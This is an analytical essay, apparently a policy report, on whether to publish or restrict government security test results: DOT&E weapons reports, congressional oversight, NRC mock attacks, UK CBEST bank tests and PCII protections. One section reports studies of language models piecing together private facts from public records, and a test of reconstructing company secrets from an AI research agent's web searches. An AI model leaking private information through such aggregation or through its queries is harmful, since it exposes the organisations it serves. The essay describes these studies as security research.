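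*The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen 2005) traced how agencies used the theory to refuse requests for records. David Pozen, then a law student, accepted the basic idea but objected to how agencies used it in court, which they did more aggressively after September 2001. An agency can agree that a document is harmless by itself and still say that some adversary may hold the missing piece that would make it harmful. The agency need not identify the piece, and no requester can prove that it doesn't exist. Pozen called such claims unfalsifiable and open to abuse, and he wanted judges to examine them more closely than precedent required.

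Jaffer (2010) made a similar distinction in *The Mosaic Theory*. He wrote that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that officials usually offer it as an argument for withholding information. The Pentagon's 2026 warning about "vulnerability profiles" fits this description well.

The department could have checked its warning by experiment. The FBI ran a test called Operation Mosaic, which its director, William Webster, described in a 1982 article on how requesters might combine innocuous records. Judge Williams mentioned the test in a 2019 court opinion. Officials have known for more than forty years that they can test claims about aggregation.

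*Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) describes a wartime case in which an audit found that routine flight filings, each harmless alone, had together let an adversary anticipate a third of bombing missions. Commanders changed their procedures, and the share fell to one in twenty. However, the filings described upcoming missions, whereas a DOT&E report describes a test that may be a year old.

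### Can language models assemble the pieces?

Adam Klein, a former chairman of the US government's privacy oversight board, argues in *AI and Declassification* (2024) that foreign services could use language models, which predict missing text, to guess the words behind redactions. They could train a model on stolen American documents, compare redacted versions with full ones, and run it over far more pages than their analysts could read. Most guesses might be wrong, but a few good ones would justify the effort. Klein did not measure any of this. Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, makes a related argument in *Leaving the FOIA Window Open*, a thesis on how AI could combine bulk data that agencies release to requesters.

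Al Ameen's experiment, published in September 2026, comes closer to a measurement. He invented sixteen firms and wrote a complete set of private facts for each, along with the public records that such a firm would leave. For each firm, he gave four language models all the public records and asked 128 questions that a rival might want answered, such as whether the firm was preparing to raise money. The models were supposed to decline when the evidence was insufficient. Each model faced 1,842 questions with scorable answers across the sixteen firms.

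The models did badly. The best got 212 answers right and the most cautious got 55, while a program that ignored the records and always gave the most common answer got 479. For 56 of the 128 questions, no model and neither version of Al Ameen's own analysis program gave a correct answer for any firm. When a model backed its answer with accurate quotations from the records, it was right between 49 and 73 percent of the time. Even these right answers were often lucky. Reviewers found that the quotations established the answer in 65 percent of such cases for one model and only 3 percent for another.

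When Al Ameen added 64 articles and interviews that stated some of the private facts in plain prose, each model gave about 200 to 255 more correct answers. The models were fairly good at finding facts that had been written down but poor at working out those that hadn't. If this carries over to test reports, a model could quickly list every Pentagon system that DOT&E has called vulnerable, with dates and contractors, but would have much more trouble deducing how to break into one.

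That conclusion needs caution because the firms were fictional and none of the four models was among the strongest available in 2026. Each model read only the records it was given, whereas a foreign service could let a stronger model search for more and have analysts check its leads. The paper also shows that aggregation can reveal a lot without a language model, even from ordinary technical records that no classification officer would think of withholding. Al Ameen's program used public internet address records to identify 23 suppliers of the software company Palantir, none of which the company had named in the text he collected. He also used public security certificates to track the growth of one Palantir system from 38 numbered machines in October 2023 to 483 in August 2026.

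Al Ameen also tested ways of hiding a fact. Replacing it with a true but vaguer statement hid it from all four models and needed 40 percent less editing than deleting the sentence. But he placed each fact in only one document, while the F-35 facts that DOT&E withheld from its 2021 report appeared in more than one.

Other researchers are building tests of the same kind. In *MosaicLeaks* (2026), an observer tries to reconstruct a company's secrets using only the web searches that an AI research agent makes while working with the company's private documents. Such tests could help a government learn what its own staff give away, though search queries are very different from published test reports.

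### Attacks that nobody traces

Pentagon officials have not publicly identified an attack that began with a published DOT&E, GAO or CISA report. *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classifies the 2026 removal of DOT&E's reports as a response to a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm.

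This silence proves little, because attackers don't say what they read beforehand and their victims often don't know that an attack took place. The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) raised the second point as one of his objections to Swire's comparison of computers with physical defences, saying that people may not notice a hacked computer as they would a stolen chair. A state that found a way to hack a missile might not use it until a war. If American investigators did trace an intrusion to a public report, they would probably classify the finding.

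The same lack of evidence doesn't support secrecy, however, and the officials who want secrecy are much better placed to test whether the reports help attackers. They could give one red team the 25 years of public reports and a strong language model, give another team the same model without the reports, and compare how far each gets against the same system. Klein recommends a version of this, in which agencies try models on documents before releasing them. If the reports clearly helped the first team, officials could show the result to the defence committees in secret and withhold the passages responsible. Removing old editions would be harder to justify, because POGO still keeps them in its public archive.

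Those who want names and verdicts published would have to show that publication speeds up repairs. They could compare how long the Pentagon takes to fix similar flaws in systems that DOT&E names and in systems whose results stay classified. GAO has the access to make this comparison if the Pentagon cooperates. Finding no difference would seriously weaken the case for naming, because even a small risk needs some benefit to justify it.

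CISA would have to show that defenders act on its advisories before attackers do. It could record how often its testers find a given weakness before and after an advisory describes it, and watch honeypots for any rise in attackers' use of the same technique. CISA already collects the test results needed for the first measure.

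## Can Congress act on results the public cannot see?

Since 1996, Congress has acted on secret test results mostly by ordering new policies and reviews. It has had much less success in getting particular flaws fixed. This record only partly supports the argument that congressional oversight can make up for the lack of public reporting. Pentagon officials who want results kept inside government usually add that Congress will still see them. The public loses fairly little by not reading the full reports if the defence committees read them and make the department fix the weaknesses the testers exploited.

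### Who reads a restricted report

Members of Congress can see classified material without a security clearance because they are elected, though House members must first sign an oath not to disclose it. Their staff need a clearance and a reason to see the particular document. The Pentagon sends most classified test results to the House and Senate armed services committees and to the appropriations subcommittees that fund defence. A classified annex arrives as a separate document, which the committee keeps in a secure room. Notes on its secret contents are also classified. Members of other committees can ask to read the annex, but they have to know it exists.

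The committees also write their own classified annexes to the yearly defence bills. These set budgets for secret programmes and contain orders, such as the one that led to the inspector general's secret evaluation of December 2025. Congress can therefore respond to secret findings without making its instructions public, and agencies have good reason to obey because the same committees decide their budgets.

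Committee staff can read a CUI report at their desks without a clearance. No general law makes it a crime to disclose its contents, although separate statutes protect some kinds of CUI, such as certain technical data on weapons. Staff presumably still respect the marking because they want the department to keep sending them reports.

Members of Congress have more freedom to speak than their staff. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in a debate or a hearing. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court held the next year that a grand jury could not question him or his aide about that meeting. The Senate can still expel a member who discloses its confidential business. A staff member who leaks a document to a reporter can lose a clearance or go to prison.

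A member who has read a secret verdict of "not survivable" can therefore question a general in private or put a condition in the next bill, but cannot normally tell voters why. A careful member can raise some of the matter in public, for instance by asking an admiral at an open hearing whether the Navy has fixed every flaw in DOT&E's November 2023 report, whose title is public. The admiral may answer that the details are classified, but could answer "no" without disclosing anything useful to an enemy.

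### Patrols and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two kinds of oversight to answer scholars who complained that Congress neglected its duty to supervise the executive branch. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress takes the initiative and inspects a sample of agency activities by reading documents, commissioning studies or holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy.

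McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer responding to complaints ("fire alarms") to conducting routine inspections ("police patrols"). Members who conduct inspections waste time on conduct that nobody objects to, and because inspections cover only a sample, they can miss the violations that a member's supporters care about most. Complaints bring those violations to the member's attention, other people do most of the work of finding them, and the member gets credit for helping. A Congress that conducts few routine inspections may therefore be supervising agencies quite well.

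That defence of Congress doesn't apply to restricted test results, because it depends on outsiders who can see enough to complain. Without them, Congress has only its patrols, which members have the least incentive to carry out. A member who spends weeks forcing the Army to repair a radio can't mention it in a campaign. Several dozen colleagues could do the same work, so each has a reason to leave it to someone else.

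Oversight that relies on complaints also works poorly for cyber flaws, even when nothing is secret. A pensioner whose cheque doesn't arrive notices and can write to a representative, but a soldier whose radio is easy to hack won't notice until an enemy hacks it. Nobody complains about such a flaw unless a tester has published something about it. Once a verdict is public, an allied air force, a rival contractor or a watchdog group such as POGO might complain to Congress.

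An inspector general can alert a congressional committee to a classified problem, and so can an engineer who works for a contractor. The order of November 20, 2026 makes this harder for the engineer, because it directs companies to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work.

### The break-in figures of 1996

In May 1996 GAO published the kind of rates that DOT&E has never given for its tests of military headquarters. The Defense Information Systems Agency had attacked Defense Department computers about 38,000 times over the internet to test their security. Minnesota Daily's *Computer attacks on Pentagon growing, report says* (1996) gives the results as percentages, from which approximate numbers can be calculated.

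| Stage | Share of the stage before | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Test attacks | | 38,000 |
| Attacks that gained access | 65 percent | 24,700 |
| Break-ins that the target detected | 4 percent | 990 |
| Detected break-ins that the target reported to the agency | 27 percent | 270 |

Only about one break-in in 93 was both noticed and reported. This figure identified no base or command, and an attacker could do very little with it. Congress could learn from it that the department's own count of intrusions was nearly worthless, since the count would miss almost all successful attacks.

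GAO wrote the report for two Democratic senators, John Glenn and Sam Nunn, and a Republican representative, William Zeliff. Brock, a GAO director, presented it to a Senate investigations subcommittee the day it was published (Brock, 1996, *Information Security*), and the University of Minnesota's student newspaper printed its figures the next morning.

GAO made six recommendations in *Information Security* (1996), and the department fully agreed with all of them. GAO's page on the report lists four as closed and implemented. In August 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued an instruction that made it mandatory to report incidents, assess risks and correct vulnerabilities. The department also set out who was responsible for security, promised more training, and bought more intrusion-detection software.

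GAO closed the other two recommendations as not implemented. It had asked the department to put a security officer at every installation, with enough time and training for the job. The department found that many of its security staff were leaving for better-paid private-sector jobs and that it had no career path to keep them. GAO had also asked it to make sure its incident-response teams could handle the expected threat. The department finished an evaluation in May 1999, three years later, but it didn't establish that the teams could do so, and GAO issued new recommendations on the subject in March 2001.

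For some of the other recommendations too, "implemented" means only that the department wrote a policy or bought a tool, not that defenders were catching more than 4 percent of break-ins. GAO's *DOD Information Security*, a later follow-up whose subtitle begins "Serious Weaknesses Continue", describes tests of the department's general computer controls in September 1996, four months after the first report. GAO found "pervasive vulnerabilities" that insiders could use for fraud as easily as outsiders could use them to break in.

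It is also hard to credit the public report with everything on the list. GAO's page cites a new joint task force for network defence as a response to its findings. Histories of the task force usually give more weight to Eligible Receiver, a secret exercise of June 1997 in which National Security Agency testers broke into military networks, and to a series of real intrusions the following February. The Pentagon's leaders knew the exercise's results at once, while the public learned about them later and in pieces. So one of the most important reforms of the period may owe more to a secret red-team test than to the published figures. The department's leaders could order this reform themselves, though, without waiting for Congress.

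### Laws before and after the 2018 weapons report

Congress tightened the rules on weapon cybersecurity after GAO's 2018 report on weapons shocked many readers, but it had begun acting three years earlier. In November 2015, the defence act for fiscal 2016 ordered the Pentagon to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every major weapon by the end of 2019 and let it spend up to $200 million on the work. By then, members had received both public and classified test results from DOT&E for years.

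After the GAO report, the fiscal 2021 act turned this one-off exercise into a continuing duty for the Pentagon to reassess weapons as they change. The report probably helped, but a commission that Congress had set up to study cyber policy also recommended continuing assessments in March 2020, and it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

A follow-up review by GAO in March 2021 found that weapons programmes had better access to cyber experts and were doing more testing than before. However, three of the five contracts it reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements when the government signed them, and officials later added only vague ones. A contractor that was never asked to build a secure weapon can charge the government extra to make it secure, so the programme office has to pay to fix what a red team finds.

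Congress has since required a review of the Pentagon's cyber red teams and a plan for them, in a provision of the fiscal 2024 defence legislation. DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025 lists both as complete, along with two half-yearly reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee had ordered on the Joint Fires Network, which links sensors and weapons across the services. It gives the titles but no findings. The review and the reports are patrols in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, and they suggest that Congress can get regular answers, without any publicity, on a subject it has chosen.

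### Flaws that stayed open

The best direct evidence on private reporting comes from the inspector general's follow-up audit of March 2020, DODIG-2020-067. The auditors examined flaws that red teams had reported to parts of the Pentagon after exercises at combatant commands, operational tests and assessments of individual agencies. Some of the flaws dated from the previous audit, in 2012. The people responsible for the systems had mostly learned of the flaws in private, as those who favor secrecy recommend.

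The auditors concluded that the organisations did not consistently fix these flaws, or even list the unfixed ones in a formal plan with repair dates. The public summary doesn't give the share left unfixed, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a tenth or most of them. A committee with the full text is better placed to judge.

One public recommendation did name a command. DoD OIG, the inspector general's office, recommended that US Southern Command, which directs American forces in Central and South America, rank the risk of each unfixed flaw, repair the most dangerous ones immediately and put the rest in a plan approved by the command. The passage is marked "(U)" for unclassified. It identifies a headquarters with unfinished repairs, which DOT&E's annual chapters on the same kind of test do not do, and it contains no hint of how to break in.

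In June 2026, more than six years after the audit, the federal inspectors general's joint website still listed that recommendation as open. The defence committees have had all that time to ask about it. The three others on the list are for the department to work out how many red teams it needs, what training they should have and which tools they should use. An open recommendation doesn't prove that the original vulnerabilities are still there, because Southern Command may have fixed them without documenting the work to the auditors' satisfaction. The website is also an imperfect record, since the same page gives the audit's total number of recommendations as zero.

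Like red-team findings, recommendations from other cybersecurity audits can stay open for years. The Defense Department inspector general's yearly summaries, which cover many kinds of audit, show that the department had closed 200 of 530 cybersecurity recommendations by the end of September 2019, leaving 330 open. By August 2020, it had closed 197 of 656, leaving 459 open. In both years, the oldest dated from 2011. The department was closing recommendations at a steady rate, but auditors were adding new ones faster. Many of the recommendations concern out-of-date paperwork rather than holes that an intruder could use.

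The 2020 audit shows that telling the responsible people in private was not enough, but it has no comparison group of published flaws, so it doesn't show that telling the public would have worked better. The closest comparison is the F-35, whose cyber deficiencies have persisted despite years of public criticism.

### When nobody writes the report

All of this assumes that somebody ran the test and recorded the result. That has become less certain since May 2025, when Hegseth cut DOT&E's civilian staff. Authorised posts fell from 126 to 30, though only 106 were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth expected the change to save $300 million a year and help the department get good weapons to troops sooner.

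GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results. The office's action officers, who follow individual weapons, told GAO that they each now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They expected more weapons to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". No disclosure rule would reveal these shortfalls, because they would appear in neither the public report nor the secret one.

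Some of the cuts reduced the office's ability to handle classified results. DOT&E relies on the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, to store its raw test data. When work on the support contract stopped, the action officers had trouble accessing the data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure workspace they need to read and discuss classified tests, a loss that matters more as the Pentagon classifies more of its work.

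The cyber testers fared better than most. GAO reports that the Cyber Assessment Program, which tests military headquarters, went from ten authorised posts to five in June 2025 and was back to nine by January 2026, while the office as a whole had recovered only to 45. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), GAO found gaps in expertise on electronic warfare (attacks on radio and radar signals).

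Published counts of the weapons programmes on DOT&E's shrinking oversight list differ partly because they cover different kinds of testing. GAO counts every programme for which DOT&E oversees operational tests, live-fire tests or both. Its count stayed between 237 and 266 for four years, then fell from 265 to 173. The lower figures in POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* cover only operational testing, and DOT&E kept some programmes under live-fire oversight after dropping them from operational oversight. Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the cut, but GAO's table shows that it is the number after.

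The drop of 92 overstates the loss somewhat. DOT&E told GAO that some programmes had finished their tests or been cancelled, and that it had merged others into a single entry. But it also removed some because it decided they no longer needed its attention, and Congress may have less say in such decisions than it used to. POGO reports that Amy Henninger, now the director, declined at her confirmation hearing to promise to keep honouring requests from Congress to oversee particular programmes.

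Many new weapons never get onto the list. The Pentagon develops a growing number through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route that skips some of the usual steps. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to monitor more of these, but by February 2026 only 15 of about 110 were on the list. Action officers told GAO they worried that the armed services would use the route to avoid realistic testing. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a serious flaw for this reason, but such a case would be hard to find because the test that would have revealed the flaw was never done.

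Even the tests that take place can leave large gaps. DOT&E issued 28 evaluations of individual systems in fiscal 2025, and in ten of them it lacked the data to fully judge effectiveness, suitability or survivability. The limitations it lists include networks that the cyber testers were not allowed to touch. DOT&E considered 16 of 26 tests adequate, about the same share as in the previous nine years, so the staff cuts had not yet visibly affected that measure. Many of those tests were probably planned before the cuts.

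Because GAO published its report, two members of Congress outside the defence committees' leadership were able to challenge the Secretary in public and in detail. GAO briefed the staff of the four defence panels on its early findings in May 2026 and published the report on June 30, addressed to the chair and senior opposition member of each panel. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Norcross, who sent Hegseth 26 questions in August, are not among those eight people, though both sit on armed services committees. The copy of their letter from Warren's office cites GAO's slides page by page, and its first footnote is to the Military Times article.

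Congress tried to act before the report came out. The defence act of December 2025 required the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. The statement accompanying the 2026 spending law gave the office 60 days to explain how the reorganisation had affected testing. Military Times reports that Congress still didn't have that explanation in May. A deadline in a classified annex may be even easier to miss than a public one, because nobody outside the committees would know about it.

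### Why flaws stay open

Secrecy is only one possible reason the Pentagon is slow to fix the flaws its red teams find. Cost, technical difficulty and weak incentives may matter as much.

Lack of money explains missing tests better than it explains missing repairs. The security staff who left in the 1990s could earn more elsewhere. In its chapter for fiscal 2023, DOT&E wrote that it needed more red-team resources to imitate advanced attackers because commanders were asking for more realistic exercises. Three of the four recommendations still open from the 2020 audit are about the size and equipment of the red teams. Publishing results would not directly fix these shortages, but it might help persuade Congress to provide more money.

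Technical difficulty is an obstacle for weapons. Over the nine years before fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged only 40 of 132 systems fully survivable, and in fiscal 2025, 6 of 12. It attributes the recent failures mainly to cyber vulnerabilities. The weapons differ from year to year, so the figures show how hard it is to build a secure weapon rather than how long it takes to repair one. But difficulty can't explain the default passwords that GAO described in 2018, or why organisations failed to write down their unfixed flaws in a plan, which takes a few hours and very little money.

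That failure suggests a problem with incentives. A programme manager has to deliver on time and within budget, and fixing a cyber vulnerability threatens both. Nobody will notice a skipped repair unless the weapon is attacked, and if that happens in ten years' time, somebody else will be in charge. The contracts GAO reviewed in 2021 made this worse because the government had to pay for security it had not asked for at the start.

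Secrecy probably does most of its damage here, because it removes one of the few things that might worry a manager. But the F-35's record suggests that secrecy is not the main cause of the problem. Secrecy inside the department may do more harm than secrecy towards the public, since the 2012 audit found that red teams' reports were not reaching even the organisations the teams had tested.

Congress can use funding to give a programme an incentive to fix its flaws without publicising them. It often withholds part of an office's budget until the office delivers an overdue report, and it could do the same for repairs. A bill could withhold some of a programme's money until independent testers confirm that the programme has fixed the flaws in a particular classified report. The public text would need to give only the report's title and date. The testers would have to attack the system again,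 as DOT&E wanted for the Pentagon's certificate system, and they would need the staff to do it.

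## How secrecy works when private operators are tested

A company that owns a pipeline can usually refuse a government test, while a weapons programme office can't easily do so because it works for the same department as its testers. If companies expect a bad result to become public, they may refuse the test, or accept it but steer the testers away from their worst systems. This gives officials a reason for confidentiality besides keeping information from attackers. CISA (2024) relies on this reasoning when it writes that its information-protection programme "encourages participation in security assessments" by legally protecting what operators share.

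Governments test private operators under quite different rules, so it is possible to compare what happens with and without the operator's consent.

| | US nuclear plants | UK banks and insurers | Other US infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can compel the test | the nuclear regulator, under a 2005 law | financial regulators, whose requests are hard to refuse | usually nobody |
| Who sees the detailed result | the plant, the regulator and two congressional committees | the firm and its regulators | the operator, CISA and officials who need it |
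| What the public gets | yearly totals, and a rough rating for each plant | a yearly account of common weaknesses, without names | an occasional anonymized advisory |
| What follows a failure | extra guards or barriers at once, then repairs, with penalties up to closure | a repair plan that supervisors can follow up | advice, which the operator may ignore |

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, tests whether a plant's guards could stop armed saboteurs. Its "force-on-force" exercises simulate physical attacks, but the NRC has to make the same decisions as a cyber red team about what to publish. Inspectors walk round the site, study where the guards stand and play out attacks on a model of the plant. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from serving special-operations troops. A mock attacking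 force, using electronic gear instead of live weapons, tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The plant knows about the exercise in advance, unlike the targets of CISA's no-notice tests, because it has to supply a second set of guards while the regular ones protect the site.

The NRC runs these exercises at each site every three years. By law, it must report to Congress each year on the result of each exercise and what the plant did about it. The latest edition of its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 2025, when the NRC inspected 17 power plants and one factory that handles highly enriched uranium, and planned two exercises at each. Bad weather stopped two of the 36 exercises, and a government shutdown stopped another.

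Of the 33 exercises that went ahead, the NRC rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the attackers destroy some of the equipment they are targeting but not a complete set. In an ineffective one, the guards fail to show that they can carry out the defence plan the NRC approved. The failure rate was about 6 percent, or 9 percent including the marginal result. Publishing this rate seems unlikely to help a saboteur, but DOT&E has never published a similar one for the military headquarters it tests.

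People who live near a particular plant learn much less. The NRC doesn't name the sites of the two ineffective exercises. It publishes a rating of each plant's security findings, but only as "Green", meaning very low significance, or "greater-than-Green". It withholds details of the more serious findings to keep them from possible attackers.

The NRC's public findings could work like DOT&E's verdicts, which give a name and a judgement but no method. However, all eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 led only to Green findings, so the public sees the same colour for a plant that lost a mock attack as for one with a minor lapse in checking visitors. Green may be the right rating, because the NRC rates the shortcoming behind the result, but outsiders can't check it.

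Readers can infer more from the totals for the uranium factories, because only two sites hold the most sensitive uranium and the NRC names both. They are in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee. The NRC reports a combined three violations of access-control rules at the two sites in 2025, so each violation occurred at one of two known places.

The fuller account goes to Congress in a separate enclosure marked "Official Use Only—Security-Related Information". A federal regulation, 10 CFR 2.390, lets the commission withhold the enclosure from the public, according to the letter that accompanied the report on June 16 (NRC, 2026). The commission had nothing classified to report for 2025, so all the restricted material is unclassified. The commission sent the letter to the chairs of one Senate committee, one House committee and three of their subcommittees, with copies to the senior opposition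 members, and asked them to limit the enclosure to people with a need to know.

The NRC has much more power to force repairs than the Pentagon's testers do. It makes a plant's owner add protection, such as more armed guards, until the owner corrects the problem. It can then fine the owner, or suspend or revoke the licence. Plant owners therefore have a stronger reason to fix a weak fence than weapons programme managers have to fix their software.

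The totals are less useful for judging whether security is improving. Findings from all NRC security inspections fell by 48 percent in 2025, to 64. Cyber inspections still produced 41 of the 61 findings at power plants. The NRC attributes the fall partly to fewer problems in some areas and partly to its move towards "risk-informed" inspection. It carried out 162 inspections, down from 180. Readers can't tell how much of the fall came from better security and how much from inspectors looking at less.

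### An industry that could not refuse

The nuclear industry's response to an earlier version of these tests is probably the best evidence on what companies do about an embarrassing test they can't decline. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) describes that response. Edwin Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stricter nuclear security.

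By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of them, the mock attackers did enough simulated damage to have caused a meltdown, although the owners had strengthened their defences before the tests. According to Lyman, the embarrassed industry pushed the NRC to end the programme, which it did that summer. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent. Managers rejected it, staff leaked their concerns to the press, and the NRC had to restart the tests.

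The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. Lyman writes that the commission was about to agree when the attacks of September 11, 2001 made weakening security politically unpopular. In 2005, Congress made NRC-run exercises compulsory. Plants have done much better since. Lyman puts failures at 5 to 10 percent of plants a year, although the NRC counted no ineffective exercises in 2020 or 2024.

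In April 2026 the commissioners returned to the industry's idea. After the 2026 to 2028 cycle, the NRC plans to observe a single exercise that each plant conducts itself. It says the new design will focus on plants "self-identifying program deficiencies". Lyman calls the change legally dubious and says the commission's staff had not offered it as an option.

Cost may explain the industry's lobbying as well as embarrassment does, since Lyman also reports that owners objected to paying for stronger defences. Either way, the companies couldn't refuse the test, so they tried to change its rules. The 1998 leak helped save the programme because it let people outside the NRC object. If the annual report shows no ineffective exercises in 2030, readers will need to know who designed the attacks before they treat that result as reassuring.

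### Anonymous banks

Britain's financial regulators have run a programme called CBEST since 2014. Testers attack the live systems of important banks, insurers, asset managers and financial market infrastructures, such as payment systems. They imitate state hackers, organised criminals or disloyal employees, depending on which would be most plausible and damaging for each firm.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), last updated in January 2026, is the latest edition of the public findings. It pools 13 assessments and names no firm. The testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Some of the weaknesses resemble those CISA finds. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, helpdesks did little to check who was calling, and poorly tuned monitoring missed the early stages of attacks. For the first time, the regulators matched common techniques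 to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that CISA uses in its advisories.

The regulators don't say how many of the 13 firms had each weakness, although CISA has published similar rates for its own assessments without naming anyone.

The firms also rated their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and they scored above their targets in every area. These scores are consistent with the break-ins, since a firm can know a lot about hackers and still store passwords badly. But regulators who relied on the self-ratings would have had a more favorable view of the firms than the testers gave them.

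A bank has an unusually good reason to want anonymity, because news that testers had taken over its systems could lead customers to withdraw their money before any real attacker arrived. Anonymity also has fewer drawbacks here than in CISA's advisories, because regulators know the bank's name. If the bank does nothing about a failed test, it has to explain itself to them, and they can restrict its business. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) explains that regulators also use the lessons from these tests to set their supervisory priorities.

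The firm, however, hires the testers from a list of accredited companies, and a tester who hopes for another contract may hesitate to embarrass the client. The regulators strongly encourage firms to change testers between assessments and promise closer scrutiny of those that don't. They give variety of methods as a reason. Rotation should also reduce leniency, though the regulators don't mention it.

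The regulators have become more open over time. The Financial Conduct Authority's undated notice *Cyber resilience good practice for firms* announces that the regulators are publishing the yearly report "in full for the first time". The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024), published in the programme's tenth year, gave its aim as helping the whole financial sector. The tests continued after the reports became public, and in 2024 the regulators added a related scheme for a wider range of firms. Publishing anonymous findings evidently didn't make the testing unworkable. This is weak evidence about consent, though, since few banks would want to refuse their own regulator.

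Britain's tests are also tougher than those most American banks face. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* says regular assessments by US regulators "pale in comparison". A detailed public report on a mild assessment could be less useful than a vague one on a serious simulated attack.

### Legal protection for volunteers

Most other American infrastructure operators decide for themselves whether to let government testers in. To encourage them, officials can offer to protect the information they submit. If an operator submits information voluntarily and CISA finds that it qualifies as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), the Homeland Security Act of 2002 exempts it from the Freedom of Information Act. According to CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*, the government also shields it from state and local disclosure laws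 and from use in civil lawsuits or "for regulatory purposes".

The last two protections prevent a customer from using the protected report to sue and a regulator from using it to impose a penalty, which goes well beyond keeping secrets from attackers. Federal regulations (eCFR) still provide for public warnings based on such information, as long as officials protect the source where appropriate. CISA's anonymized advisories fit these rules well.

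An operator therefore risks little by agreeing to a test or by ignoring the result. In the case described in CISA's advisory AA24-326A, the operator's leaders had already set aside their own staff's warning about the flaw that the testers used. The PCII rules would not have required them to act on a second warning.

Some operators don't volunteer even on these terms. Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, shut down its pipeline after a ransomware attack on May 7, 2021. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees pipeline security. Watson Coleman (2021), in *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline*, told a House hearing that the agency had asked Colonial at least 13 times to take part in physical and cyber reviews. The company had left some of the agency's emails unanswered.

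Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, denied that the company had refused the reviews. He said it had postponed them because of COVID-19 and a move to a new building, CyberScoop reports. The pandemic is a poor excuse for postponing the cyber review, which Government Technology says had been available online since at least July 2020. Stars and Stripes' *Colonial hack exposed government's light-touch oversight of pipeline cybersecurity* (2021) reports that TSA had completed 23 such reviews in the first five months of 2021. Colonial agreed to its own review three weeks after the attack.

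The Colonial case shows that an offer of confidentiality is not always enough to persuade a company to let testers in. It does not show that Colonial was afraid of publicity. The company may have had more urgent things to do, and nobody could penalise it for waiting. TSA's reviews were also milder than a red-team test. The hackers appear to have used a former employee's remote-access login, which a review might or might not have caught.

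Within weeks, TSA issued compulsory rules requiring pipeline companies to report breaches, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and check themselves against TSA's guidance. Those first rules did not require companies to allow outside testing, so the government could now order Colonial to assess itself but still had to rely on what the company reported.

### Cloud companies that kept the testers out

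In its report for fiscal 2021, DOT&E wrote that the Pentagon was storing highly sensitive, classified data on commercial clouds, which are large computer systems that companies rent out. The contracts did not let military red teams independently test the companies' infrastructure. Nickolas Guertin, then the nominee to lead DOT&E, told senators this was "a severe limitation", according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOD's testing chief wants cloud contracts to allow for more security checks* (2022).

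Several contractors offered to let the Pentagon's testers work alongside their own. DOT&E welcomed this as a first step but did not consider it equal to an independent test. A company that takes part in planning an attack knows what is coming and can influence which systems the attackers try. A year later, DOT&E reported that it was planning assessments with Amazon Web Services but that contracts with cloud vendors still ruled out independent ones.

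DOT&E doesn't say why the companies wanted these limits. They probably weren't worried only about publication, because the Pentagon would have classified any detailed findings about systems that hold secret data. A cloud company might also worry about showing outsiders how its systems work, or about an outage, which a promise of secrecy would not prevent.

Congress used Pentagon contracts to solve part of the problem. Section 1553 of the defence act for fiscal 2023 ordered the department to adopt a testing plan for clouds that hold classified data. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2023 National Defense Authorization Act* quotes the requirement that future contracts permit "independent, threat-realistic assessments". An analyst warned in Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA's cloud cyber-testing provision marks another hefty DOD compliance lift, analyst says* (2023) that compliance could take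 a massive effort.

The first such test took place between April and June 2024, about a year and a half after the law. According to DOT&E's *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)-Related Enterprise Information Technology Initiatives*, military testers attacked the cloud behind the Pentagon's version of Microsoft Office 365 for its secret network. The Pentagon's programme office had cancelled a broader early assessment because it chose not to test before putting the system into use. The law got the testers access to the cloud, but DOT&E planned to classify its report, so the public knows that the test happened but not how well the cloud withstood it.

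### What the Missile Defense Agency put off limits

A government body can also weaken a test it has accepted. In May 2017, the Missile Defense Agency shot down a target resembling an intercontinental missile for the first time. A month later, the Army Research Laboratory looked for cyber flaws in the parts of the ground-based system used in that intercept.

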